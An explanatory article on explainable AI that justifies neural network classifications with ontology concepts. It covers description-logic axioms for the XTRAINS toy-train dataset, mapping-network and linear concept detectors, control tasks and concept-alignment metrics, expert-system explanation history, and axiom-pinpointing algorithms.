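# Justifying neural network decisions with ontology concepts

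## Networks, concepts and ontologies

Justifying neural network decisions with ontology concepts is a line of research in explainable artificial intelligence, which studies how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A neural network can sort images or medical records with high accuracy without giving reasons for its answers. Researchers read human concepts, such as "has a passenger car", from the network's internal activity and combine them with an ontology, a formal description of the domain. A reasoning program can then derive the network's answer from the concepts and the ontology, and a person can check each step. The derivation does not necessarily describe how the network itself arrived at the answer.

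### From input to output

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and passes through layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the activation is 0. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of 1.2, which is also the activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a yes/no classifier, a single neuron at the end produces a number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as "yes" if it is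 above some threshold, usually 0.5.

The network's weights start out random. Training repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In image classifiers, the early layers are usually convolutional, meaning that a small grid of weights slides across the whole picture and responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The last layers are usually fully connected (or "dense"), so each neuron receives every activation from the layer before.

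A neural network's activations don't come with meaningful names, whereas a reader of a tax program can follow what happens to a variable called "income". *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) attributes this difficulty to the fact that networks compute with vectors and matrices of real numbers, which have no obvious declarative meaning. The dense part of one of the paper's networks takes in and produces 10,480 activations for every image, and a complete list of them would be accurate but useless to almost anyone.

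A network can represent a concept across several neurons. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides the field's methods into those that look for a concept in a single neuron and those that look for it in the activations of a whole layer. For a whole layer, researchers typically train a concept detector, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs "present" or "absent". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's detectors are small neural networks, which they call mapping networks.

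### Ontologies, axioms and facts

In this literature, a concept is a property that people have defined and that an input has or lacks. An ontology names the concepts of a domain and states how they are related. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) give a university example in which "Every researcher is a person with a PhD title" is an axiom, or general statement, and "Bob is a researcher" is a fact about one individual. Specialists call the set of axioms the TBox and the set of facts the ABox.

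Most ontologies of this kind use a description logic. Most description logics are decidable parts of first-order logic, so a program can always determine in finite time whether a statement follows from the others. OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, is based on description logics. Readers need only a handful of symbols to follow this literature, but *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) is a self-contained introduction to the full formalism.

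Whoever writes the ontology also chooses its level of detail. One could describe a drawing of a train by its lines, squares and circles, or by its wagons and their cargo. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose wagons and cargo, reasoning that people justify themselves to each other at a convenient level of detail, which is rarely that of lines.

### The toy trains

Their images come from XTRAINS, a dataset modelled on a set of toy trains that two machine-learning researchers, Larson and Michalski, devised in the 1970s. De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite generated its 500,000 pictures, each 152 × 152 pixels (*Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset*, 2020). Each shows a locomotive with one to four wagons against a random piece of a photograph. Wagons are short or long (24 or 34 pixels), come with six wall shapes and five roof shapes, and may carry cargo, drawn as geometric figures of eight kinds.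 The train can sit anywhere in the frame and tilt by up to 30 degrees. To add noise, the generator thickens some walls and leaves out up to a tenth of the train's pixels. Every picture has 39 yes/no labels and 8 numerical ones.

A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, a freight wagon holds figures that are not circles, and an empty wagon holds nothing. A reinforced car has two walls on each side.

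In the axioms, "has" links a train to its parts. Read ∃has.PassengerCar as "has at least one passenger car", ∀has.EmptyWagon as "has nothing but empty wagons", and ≥ 2 has.FreightWagon as "has at least two freight wagons". The signs ⊓, ⊔ and ¬ are "and", "or" and "not". Two further signs turn descriptions into axioms: A ⊑ B means that every A is a B, and A ≡ B means that the As and the Bs are exactly the same things. These are the axioms for types A and B, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite print them:

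| Axiom | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | The type A trains are exactly the war trains and the empty trains. |
| ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain | Whatever has a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. |
| EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon | An empty train has only empty wagons and locomotives, and at least one empty wagon. |
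| TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | The type B trains are exactly the passenger trains and the long freight trains. |
| ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊓ LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 2 has.PassengerCar) ⊑ PassengerTrain | Whatever has a long passenger car, or two passenger cars of any length, is a passenger train. |
| LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train. |
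| (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain | Whatever has two long wagons, or three wagons of any length, is a long train. |
| (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain | Whatever has two freight wagons is a freight train. |

Type C covers rural trains and mixed trains. A rural train has an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagon. A mixed train has an empty wagon, a freight wagon and a passenger car.

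The choice between ⊑ and ≡ affects which conclusions a reasoner can draw. The axiom TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain works in both directions, so a type B train that is not a passenger train must be a long freight train. The freight axiom works in only one direction. A train with two freight wagons is a freight train, but no axiom requires a freight train to have two, so a reasoner cannot conclude that a train with only one freight wagon is not a freight train.

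"Follows from" has an exact sense here. An interpretation assigns a set of individuals to every concept name, and it satisfies A ⊑ B when the first set lies inside the second. An interpretation that satisfies every axiom and every fact is a model of the ontology. The ontology entails a statement, written with the sign ⊨, when the statement holds in all of its models, which is how *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) defines the entailment of one concept's inclusion in another. Suppose the facts are that train t has wagon w₁, that w₁ is a reinforced car, that t has wagon w₂, and that w₂ is a passenger car. The second axiom in the table makes t a war train, and the first makes it type A. No model of the axioms and these facts leaves t out of type A. (The axioms allow w₁ and w₂ to be the same wagon.)

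This logic does not treat unrecorded facts as false. If the only recorded fact about t is that it has an empty wagon, it does not follow that t is an empty train, because in some models t also has an unrecorded loaded wagon.

None of the printed axioms mentions a circle. The program that drew the pictures links the word PassengerCar to a round figure. Logic alone cannot get from pixels to the concept, so the concept detectors have to supply that link.

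### The three main networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wanted to justify the outputs of three convolutional networks, which they call the main networks. They trained one for each type of train, each with a different architecture and a single output neuron. Each network learned from 25,000 images, balanced between trains of its type and others, and reached about 99% accuracy on a balanced test set of 10,000 images. Separate yes/no networks suit the task because a train can belong to more than one type. For example, a train with a long, reinforced wagon that holds a circle is both a war train and a passenger train, so it belongs to both type A and type B.

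In training, each network received only images and one label, such as "type A or not", with nothing from the ontology. A network might score 99% by doing something close to counting freight wagons or by using some unnamed regularity in the drawings, and the accuracy figure is compatible with both. The trains are a convenient but slightly odd test case because the dataset's makers used the axioms to label the images, which guarantees that the axioms are true of them. An ontology of heart disease has no such guarantee.

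### Reasons in expert systems

People wanted computer programs to give reasons they could check before deep learning existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections, and encoded its medical knowledge as if-then rules obtained from experts. One rule was roughly "if the organism is gram-negative and spherical, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that it is *Neisseria*."

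Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how a physician could question the MYCIN program with the commands WHY and HOW. In their sample session, MYCIN prints a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The reply gives the current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, then lists what the session has already established and prints the rule that needs the missing item. HOW prints the rule behind an earlier conclusion, or "You said so" if the physician had typed the item in. The program drew these answers from a tree of goals, in which it recorded every rule it had tried, whether the rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed.

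MYCIN's printouts showed the rules the program had actually run, whereas a derivation laid over a neural network does not automatically show what the network computed. But the printouts gave physicians no reason to believe the rules. Clancey's 1983 paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines the rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens teeth, but the rule states neither fact, and MYCIN could apply it without them. Physicians, too, very often could not justify rules they believed and followed when Clancey's group asked them to.

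In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled puzzling over this rule in 1975, knowing what every word meant but not seeing why the rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey no longer saw a rule's justification as an objective record of its truth, and preferred to call it a design rationale, which people revise as they apply the rule in new circumstances.

At MIT, Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, ran into the same gap with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program for dosing a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and speak their questions aloud. One of them was "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The program had no means of answering. If a user typed "why?" when it requested the patient's calcium level, it could print only its place in the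 procedure: the top goal was to begin therapy, one step was to check sensitivities, and it had reached the check for calcium. The programmer had needed the medical reasons in order to write the code, but the code ran without them, much as one can bake a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe. (The comparison is Swartout's. The trials were informal, with no formal analysis, so they establish that users raise such questions and little about how often.)

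Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer wrote the dosing program from a model of causes and general principles of treatment. The model included, for example, the fact that low potassium and too much digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. One principle was to give less of a drug when a finding in the patient adds to a danger that the drug also brings. XPLAIN recorded which cause and principle led to each step, so when a user typed "why?" at the potassium question, it explained how low potassium adds to the danger and why the dose is therefore reduced.

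XPLAIN could justify a step because the step was derived from stated knowledge. Training a neural network produces only weights, with no record of stated knowledge behind its decisions. An ontology adds such knowledge after training, from outside the network, and questions that had one answer in XPLAIN can then have different answers.

Suppose the type B network outputs "yes" for some image, and a reasoner offers this: the train is long, it is a freight train, and long freight trains are of type B. Somebody who wonders whether the output is justified could be after any of these:

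1. Does the output follow from the stated premises? This is a matter of logic, and one can check it with the axioms and facts in hand, without opening the network.
2. Did those premises produce the output? This is a matter of what went on inside the network, which may have responded to something else that tends to accompany long freight trains.
3. Do the premises support the output? This is a matter of the domain: whether the train really is long and really carries freight, and whether the axioms are sound. For toy trains the axioms are definitions. For tetracycline somebody had to know about bones and teeth.

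## Detecting ontology concepts in a network's activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use one mapping network per concept to get facts about a new picture, such as "this train is long". If a mapping network has learned something other than its concept, a logically valid derivation can still misdescribe both the picture and the main network.

### Training a mapping network

For the concept LongTrain and the type B network, the procedure goes like this:

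1. Choose the concept from the ontology.
2. Label some pictures as showing a long train or not. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 800 for training, 200 for validation (choosing between versions of the detector) and 1,000 for the final test, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.
3. Run each picture through the main network, without changing its weights, and record the activations that enter and leave its dense layers. That gives 10,464 numbers per picture for the type B network.
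4. Train the mapping network to predict the label from those numbers.
5. For a new picture, run the main network, pass the activations on and read the answer as a fact. A "yes" for picture i₁ becomes LongTrain(i₁), and a "no" becomes ¬LongTrain(i₁).

The reasoner treats a train as not being a passenger train only if a detector's "no" is recorded as a negative fact, so a "no" asserts that the concept does not apply.

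De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two sizes of mapping network. The small one is a single neuron that takes in all the activations. They included a larger one, with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, because they expected a single weighted sum to be too simple for many human concepts. On the type B network, the larger version has over 100,000 weights, which is a lot for 800 examples. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different samples and averaged the results.

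### Which concepts should be detectable

Their hypothesis was that a concept should be detectable if it is relevant to the main network's task, and they gave "relevant" a formal definition. Let T be the axioms of the ontology. Concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂ if there is some set A of simple facts, positive or negative, for which all of the following hold, where x is a new individual and ⊥ stands for a contradiction:

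- (T, A) ⊭ C₂(x)
- (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x)
- (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥

C₁ is relevant to C₂ if there is a situation in which C₂ does not yet follow, and adding C₁ makes it follow without causing a contradiction. For example, let A contain only LongTrain(x). A long train need not be of type B. Adding FreightTrain(x) makes x a long freight train, which the axioms classify as type B, so FreightTrain is relevant to TypeB. The definition rules out contradictions because anything follows from one. Otherwise, if A contained ¬RuralTrain(x), adding RuralTrain(x) would be enough to derive TypeB(x).

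A concept is relevant to a network when it is relevant to the ontology concept that matches the network's output. This definition doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it only predicts which concepts can be detected in the activations, and the prediction may be wrong.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested the method with 11 concepts on each of the three main networks. Accuracy was mostly highest for relevant concepts and lowest for non-relevant ones. For example, reinforced cars were easier to detect from the type A network, and rural trains from the type C network. Wagons with open roofs are irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks could not detect them from any main network.

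That last failure supports the method. The roofs are visible in the images, so a detector that could learn any visible property from 800 examples should have found them. The mapping networks therefore seem to depend on the information the main network has kept.

Two results did not fit the pattern. Long wagons are relevant to type B but were harder to detect from the type B network than other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attributed this to redundancy, because a network that already represents whether a train is a long train or a passenger train gains little from also representing long wagons. LongTrain was detectable from the type C network, although it is not relevant to type C. They attributed this to a bias in the dataset, where most type C trains happen to be long.

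### Fewer labels and fewer activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared mapping networks with ordinary image classifiers, which learn to recognise concepts such as long trains directly from pictures, without the main network. They tested four relevant concepts per main network and chose the image classifiers from 22 convolutional designs. With the same number of labelled pictures, the mapping networks usually scored higher, and their advantage was greatest when labels were scarce.

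They suggest that the activations are in a sense closer to human concepts than the pixels are. Another, more modest explanation is that the main network had already learned from 25,000 pictures to pick out a tilted train against a cluttered background photograph, and the mapping network reuses what it learned. This makes mapping networks easy to train, but it doesn't show that the main network uses the concept.

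Input Reduce is a search procedure used to study how many activations a detector needs. It starts with the layer nearest the output and trains a mapping network on all its neurons. It then discards the least important 20% of the inputs, retrains, and repeats. It keeps a new set of inputs if validation accuracy rises, or stays the same with fewer inputs. After several steps without progress, it moves one layer back and adds that layer's neurons to the best set so far. It stops when a whole layer brings no improvement. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible set.

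| Main network | Concept | Accuracy, all activations | Accuracy after Input Reduce | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| Type A | War train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Type A | Empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| Type A | Has a reinforced car | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Type B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| Type B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
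| Type B | Long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| Type B | Freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| Type C | Has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |
| Type C | Rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| Type C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
| Type C | Has a long wagon | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |

On average, the procedure kept about 5% of the activations with similar accuracy, but six of the twelve detectors needed 14 activations or fewer, while the other six needed between 453 and 2,374. The type A network seems to represent "war train" in a handful of neurons, whereas information about freight wagons is spread over hundreds.

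### Covering parts of the picture

A mapping network's high accuracy could still come from meaningless correlations among thousands of activations, so de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked for this with an occlusion test. They slid a grey square across a picture, ran each partly covered version through the main network, and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. This produced a map of which parts of the picture affect that output.

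In one example, the output of a passenger-car detector fell when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In another, the train had exactly two loaded freight wagons, and the freight-train detector's answer changed only when the square covered one of them. For a detector of "has a long wagon", the answer changed only when the square partly covered both of the train's long wagons, as it should, since one long wagon is enough.

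They made 1,200 such maps, from 12 mapping networks and 100 pictures, and judged by eye that the maps made sense for 94% of the pictures. The judges knew which concept each map was for, and people easily find sense in a picture when they know what it should show. Even so, the test is decent evidence that the detectors respond to the right part of the train. It doesn't show whether the main network's output depends on that information.

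### Linear detectors and concept activation vectors

Most researchers outside the ontology literature use linear detectors, which amount to the single-neuron mapping network. They usually call a detector a probe. Treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point z. The detector answers "present" when

v · z + b > 0

where v is the list of weights, b is the bias, and v · z is the sum of each weight times its activation. With two activations, v = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the point (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so the concept is present. The point (0.5, 0.5) gives −0.3, so it is absent. The points that give exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two answers, and v is the direction at right angles to it.

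Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named this direction the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. Some of the paper's experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. Kim and colleagues mainly used the vector in TCAV, which tests how sensitive a network's output is to the concept.

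They also warned that two sets of pictures chosen at random will still produce a vector, so they typically repeated the training 500 times against different random photographs and rejected concepts whose results were inconsistent. Even a vector that gives consistent results may not represent the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the vector had picked up what executives wear.

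### Control tasks

A layer often has far more activations than there are labelled examples. Even a linear detector can then fit almost any labelling of its training set, including a random one. Testing on new examples helps detect this, but is less reliable when the same items appear in both the training and test sets, as words do in text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked on detectors that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Such a detector could score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. To measure how much memorising a detector can do, they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. A detector can learn this only by memorising. They define:

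selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear detector scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A detector with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. With the hidden layer cut to 10 neurons, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on real parts of speech was 97.2%. Randomly switching off neurons during training, a common technique called dropout, did not reliably raise selectivity.

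The larger mapping networks for the trains also start with a layer of 10 neurons, which is a sensible size by this result. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did not report a control task. A control task for pictures would need something that recurs across pictures, as words recur across sentences. For example, each combination of wagon count and wheel size in the train pictures could get a random label.

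*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels comes from the detector alone. Its method, which prompts a language model, scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. It had the worst selectivity score of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had ranked it the most selective.

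Researchers still use the idea, often with controls fitted to the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains detectors to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a detector could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 detectors did better than this control, so their predictions relied on more than position.

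### A background that comes with the concept

A detector can also pass a control task and have learned the wrong concept. Suppose somebody wants to detect horses and has 100 pictures with a horse and 100 without. A pasture appears in 95 of the horse pictures and 5 of the others. A detector that responds only to pasture classifies 95 pictures in each group correctly, so it is 95% accurate even though it has learned nothing about horses.

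Now take test pictures in which horses and pasture are independent, so that the same share p of each group has a pasture. The detector is right about a share p of the horse pictures and 1 − p of the others. With groups of equal size, its accuracy is

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50%

whatever p is. More test pictures from the original source would never have exposed the problem, because the pasture comes along with them. A control task would not have exposed it either, since the detector has not memorised anything.

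Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured the extent of this problem in real detectors. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary linear detector on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, and then a deliberately misaligned detector. They trained the misaligned horse detector, for example, without any pictures of horses. They ran the ordinary horse detector on pictures without horses, collected 50 that it wrongly flagged, and trained the second detector to separate these from other pictures without horses.

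The misaligned detectors averaged 74% accuracy on pictures with and without the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors for a concept pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the vectors for sink and toilet had a similarity of 0.44.

The experiment shows that a detector can score in the seventies without one example of its concept, so an accuracy in that range is weak evidence by itself that a detector has learned the concept. It doesn't show that most of an ordinary detector's accuracy comes from backgrounds. The ordinary detector had already scored the false alarms as positive, so their vectors were bound to resemble those of real examples to some degree. A false alarm for "horse" might also contain a cow, whose legs and coat closely resemble a horse's.

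### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of metric for whether a detector has learned its intended concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random pictures that lack the concept. A detector that relies on pasture should do badly.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the detector's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. For a linear detector this is easy to compute, because its sum splits into a contribution from each region of the picture.
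- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the detector's score moves when the researchers flip the picture, remove its colour, add noise or swap the background, none of which should change whether the object is there.

They compared ordinary detectors with detectors trained to match the object's outline, and with averages of the two. They also tried versions that ignore position, giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears. Some of their results, with 50 positive training pictures per concept:

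| Detector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Outline, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average of ordinary and outline, ignoring position | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

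The ordinary detector falls from 82.9% to 55.1% when the backgrounds change, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this drop may come from ResNet50, since pasting a horse onto an unrelated scene creates an unusual image that could disturb the network's activations. The outline detectors drop much less but start lower, and no method exceeds 61% on the changed backgrounds.

The robustness figures are harder to interpret. The metric compares the detector's direction with the direction in which the activations moved, and in a space of many thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. A random vector would therefore score near 1 without detecting anything, so the robustness score is informative only when considered together with accuracy.

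Maps of the image regions the detectors relied on showed that ordinary car detectors often responded to the road as well as the wheels. Building detectors tended to use the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Alignment improved on most measures when the detectors ignored position, when they were trained on outlines, and when they were given more examples.

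Detectors can be more selective than this. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports linear detectors on two small language models that were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on all the others. A detector can get both scores only if the concepts are independent in the test data, unlike those in photographs of horses, so these detectors cannot have relied on one concept to find another.

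Backgrounds in XTRAINS are random, so a detector can't use them to identify a concept. It could still rely on other features of the train that tend to occur with the concept. The equivalent of hard accuracy would be a test on trains where the concept and those features occur separately.

### Detectable without being needed

The main network may not use a concept even when a detector correctly finds it in the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help distinguish between answers. Detectors could still read tense from the networks' sentence vectors, with 82.8% accuracy for one network design, compared with 82.9% when the same design was trained on mixed tenses.

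Much of that information came from ready-made word vectors, which carried tense before training on the task began. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy for that design fell to about 63%, still above the 50% baseline. Whether tense had been useful for the task again made no difference.

Ravichander and colleagues then used an artificial task without natural language, in which a network classified whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, yet a detector identified the strings that contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The researchers conclude that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a property was unnecessary if the network keeps its accuracy after the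 property is suppressed.

The detector's training data can also make a network seem to rely on a concept that it doesn't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without one artifact, the view through a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They then examined the classifier with pictures in which they had added the artifact to some of the melanomas. As the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in these pictures rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear detector assigned to the artifact also rose, to as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts and diagnoses they examined.

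Their alternative, ICON, considers all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. Where concepts overlap, it credits the shared variation to the strongest. ICON detected the artifact in early layers because it was in the picture, but attributed less than 1% of the variation to it in the last two layers, after the classifier had filtered it out. ICON's rule for shared variation is a convention and could credit the wrong concept, but Rane and colleagues also report how much of the variation no listed concept explains, which cannot be determined from an ordinary detector's accuracy.

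The LongTrain result for the type C network is similar to these cases, except that length could have helped this network, whereas tense could not help Ravichander's. In the full ontology, the three kinds of wagon in a mixed train are mutually exclusive, so a mixed train has at least three wagons and is always long. Only about 54% of all trains in the dataset are long, judging by the probabilities that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues published. The network may therefore have used length as a clue to type C, or it may have tracked length as a by-product of looking for three kinds of wagon. Alternatively, the mapping network may have inferred length from the main network's classification, since a train that the main network treats as type C is more likely than average to be long. The LongTrain detector's accuracy is compatible with all three explanations.

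For some concepts, a mapping network could be quite accurate just by inferring the concept from the main network's classification. Type A consists of war trains and empty trains, and by the dataset's probabilities only about 3% of trains are empty. A mapping network that merely output "war train" whenever the main network output "type A" would be right about 98% of the time, if the counterexamples are a random sample of other trains. The actual mapping network scored 97.2% with all the activations and 99.3% with the best four, so the smaller version probably does separate war trains from empty ones. But deriving "type A" from "war train" would be close to circular if the mapping network detected war trains mostly from the type A classification.

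The evidence is stronger that the detector for reinforced cars detects its intended concept. Many trains have a reinforced car but no passenger car, and most of those are not of type A, so the network's classification is a poor guide to whether a train has a reinforced car. The detector's 99.5% accuracy must therefore come from other information in the activations, most likely about the wagon walls themselves.

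## Deriving the output from the ontology

Once the mapping networks have supplied facts about a picture, a reasoner can combine them with the axioms and check whether the main network's output follows. Identifying which premises the conclusion depends on is harder. Researchers in description logic worked on this problem for years, mostly to help people find errors in ontologies with thousands of axioms, before anyone applied it to neural networks.

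### Minimal sets of premises

Let T be the axioms, A any facts already in the ontology, and A′ the facts from the detectors. Let φ be the statement that matches the main network's output, such as TypeB(i₁). De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite define a logical justification for φ as a set J that meets three conditions:

- J ⊆ T ∪ A ∪ A′
- J ⊨ φ
- J′ ⊭ φ for every proper subset J′ of J

The last condition requires that the output can no longer be derived from J if any member is removed. J need not have the fewest possible members, so the same output can have one justification with two members and another with four.

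In their worked case, the type B network outputs "yes" for a picture i₁. From that output and the axioms alone, a reasoner can infer only that the train is a passenger train or a long freight train. Three mapping networks then supply these facts:

A′ = {¬PassengerTrain(i₁), LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁)}

The axiom LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain implies that i₁ is a long freight train, and the axiom TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain implies that it is type B. The justification J consists of these two axioms and the facts LongTrain(i₁) and FreightTrain(i₁). Without FreightTrain(i₁), for example, we would know only that the train is long, which is not enough to derive type B. J excludes ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) because the derivation does not use it, although this fact does rule out i₁ being type B as a passenger train.

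A minimal set can still contain axioms that are stronger than necessary. The derivation needs only LongFreightTrain ⊑ TypeB, whereas the axiom in J also covers passenger trains and holds in both directions. *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies*, by Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, describes "laconic" justifications, which trim each axiom to the parts the entailment needs. They note that a justification gives the premises of a proof and leaves the reader to find the steps. In their user study, a wide range of people could not understand about 20% of the justifications, which came from more than 100 entailments in published ontologies. They addressed this by inserting intermediate conclusions, such as "i₁ is a long freight train".

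### Finding one justification

The search for justifications is called axiom pinpointing, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used an algorithm from Horridge (2011), *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies*. The simplest version, which Peñaloza (2020) sets out in *Axiom Pinpointing*, only ever removes things:

1. Start with all the axioms and facts.
2. Pick one and ask the reasoner whether φ still follows without it.
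3. If φ still follows, discard it for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat until every axiom and fact has had one test.

Testing each axiom once is enough because adding premises in a description logic never removes a conclusion. If φ does not follow from a set of axioms after one is removed, it also does not follow from any subset that lacks that axiom.

The order of removal affects which justification the algorithm finds. Suppose picture i₂ shows a train with a long passenger car and two freight wagons, and the detectors correctly report a passenger train, a long train and a freight train. If the algorithm first removes PassengerTrain(i₂), it ends with the four-member justification about long freight trains. If it first removes LongTrain(i₂), it ends with a two-member justification consisting of PassengerTrain(i₂) and the axiom for type B.

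This procedure needs one test for each axiom and fact, which Horridge considers impractical beyond a few hundred. Practical programs therefore usually collect axioms that share a name with the conclusion, add more until the conclusion follows, and only then start removing them. They can also first extract a module, a part of the ontology guaranteed to preserve the conclusion. For SNOMED, a medical ontology with over 380,000 axioms, one type of module averages about 53 axioms.

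### Finding the others

To find every justification, programs build a hitting-set tree, a method that Raymond Reiter devised for diagnosing faulty systems. For i₂ it works like this:

1. Find any justification and put it at the root. Say it is the one with PassengerTrain(i₂) and the type B axiom.
2. Delete PassengerTrain(i₂) from the full set of premises and search again. This finds the justification about long freight trains.
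3. Go back to the full set and delete the type B axiom instead. TypeB(i₂) no longer follows, so this branch ends.
4. Return to the branch without PassengerTrain(i₂), and also delete each member of the freight justification in turn. TypeB(i₂) fails every time, so there are exactly two justifications.

The branches also show what someone would have to reject to block the conclusion. Rejecting the type B axiom is enough. Otherwise, they must reject both PassengerTrain(i₂) and a member of the freight justification, such as LongTrain(i₂). Each of these combinations is called a hitting set because it contains at least one member of every justification.

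Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, has a black-box explanation service, which sends yes/no queries to an unmodified reasoner. The alternative is to alter the reasoner so that it records which axioms it uses. Horridge and colleagues tried both methods on entailments from over twenty published ontologies and found the black-box method at least as good and much easier to build.

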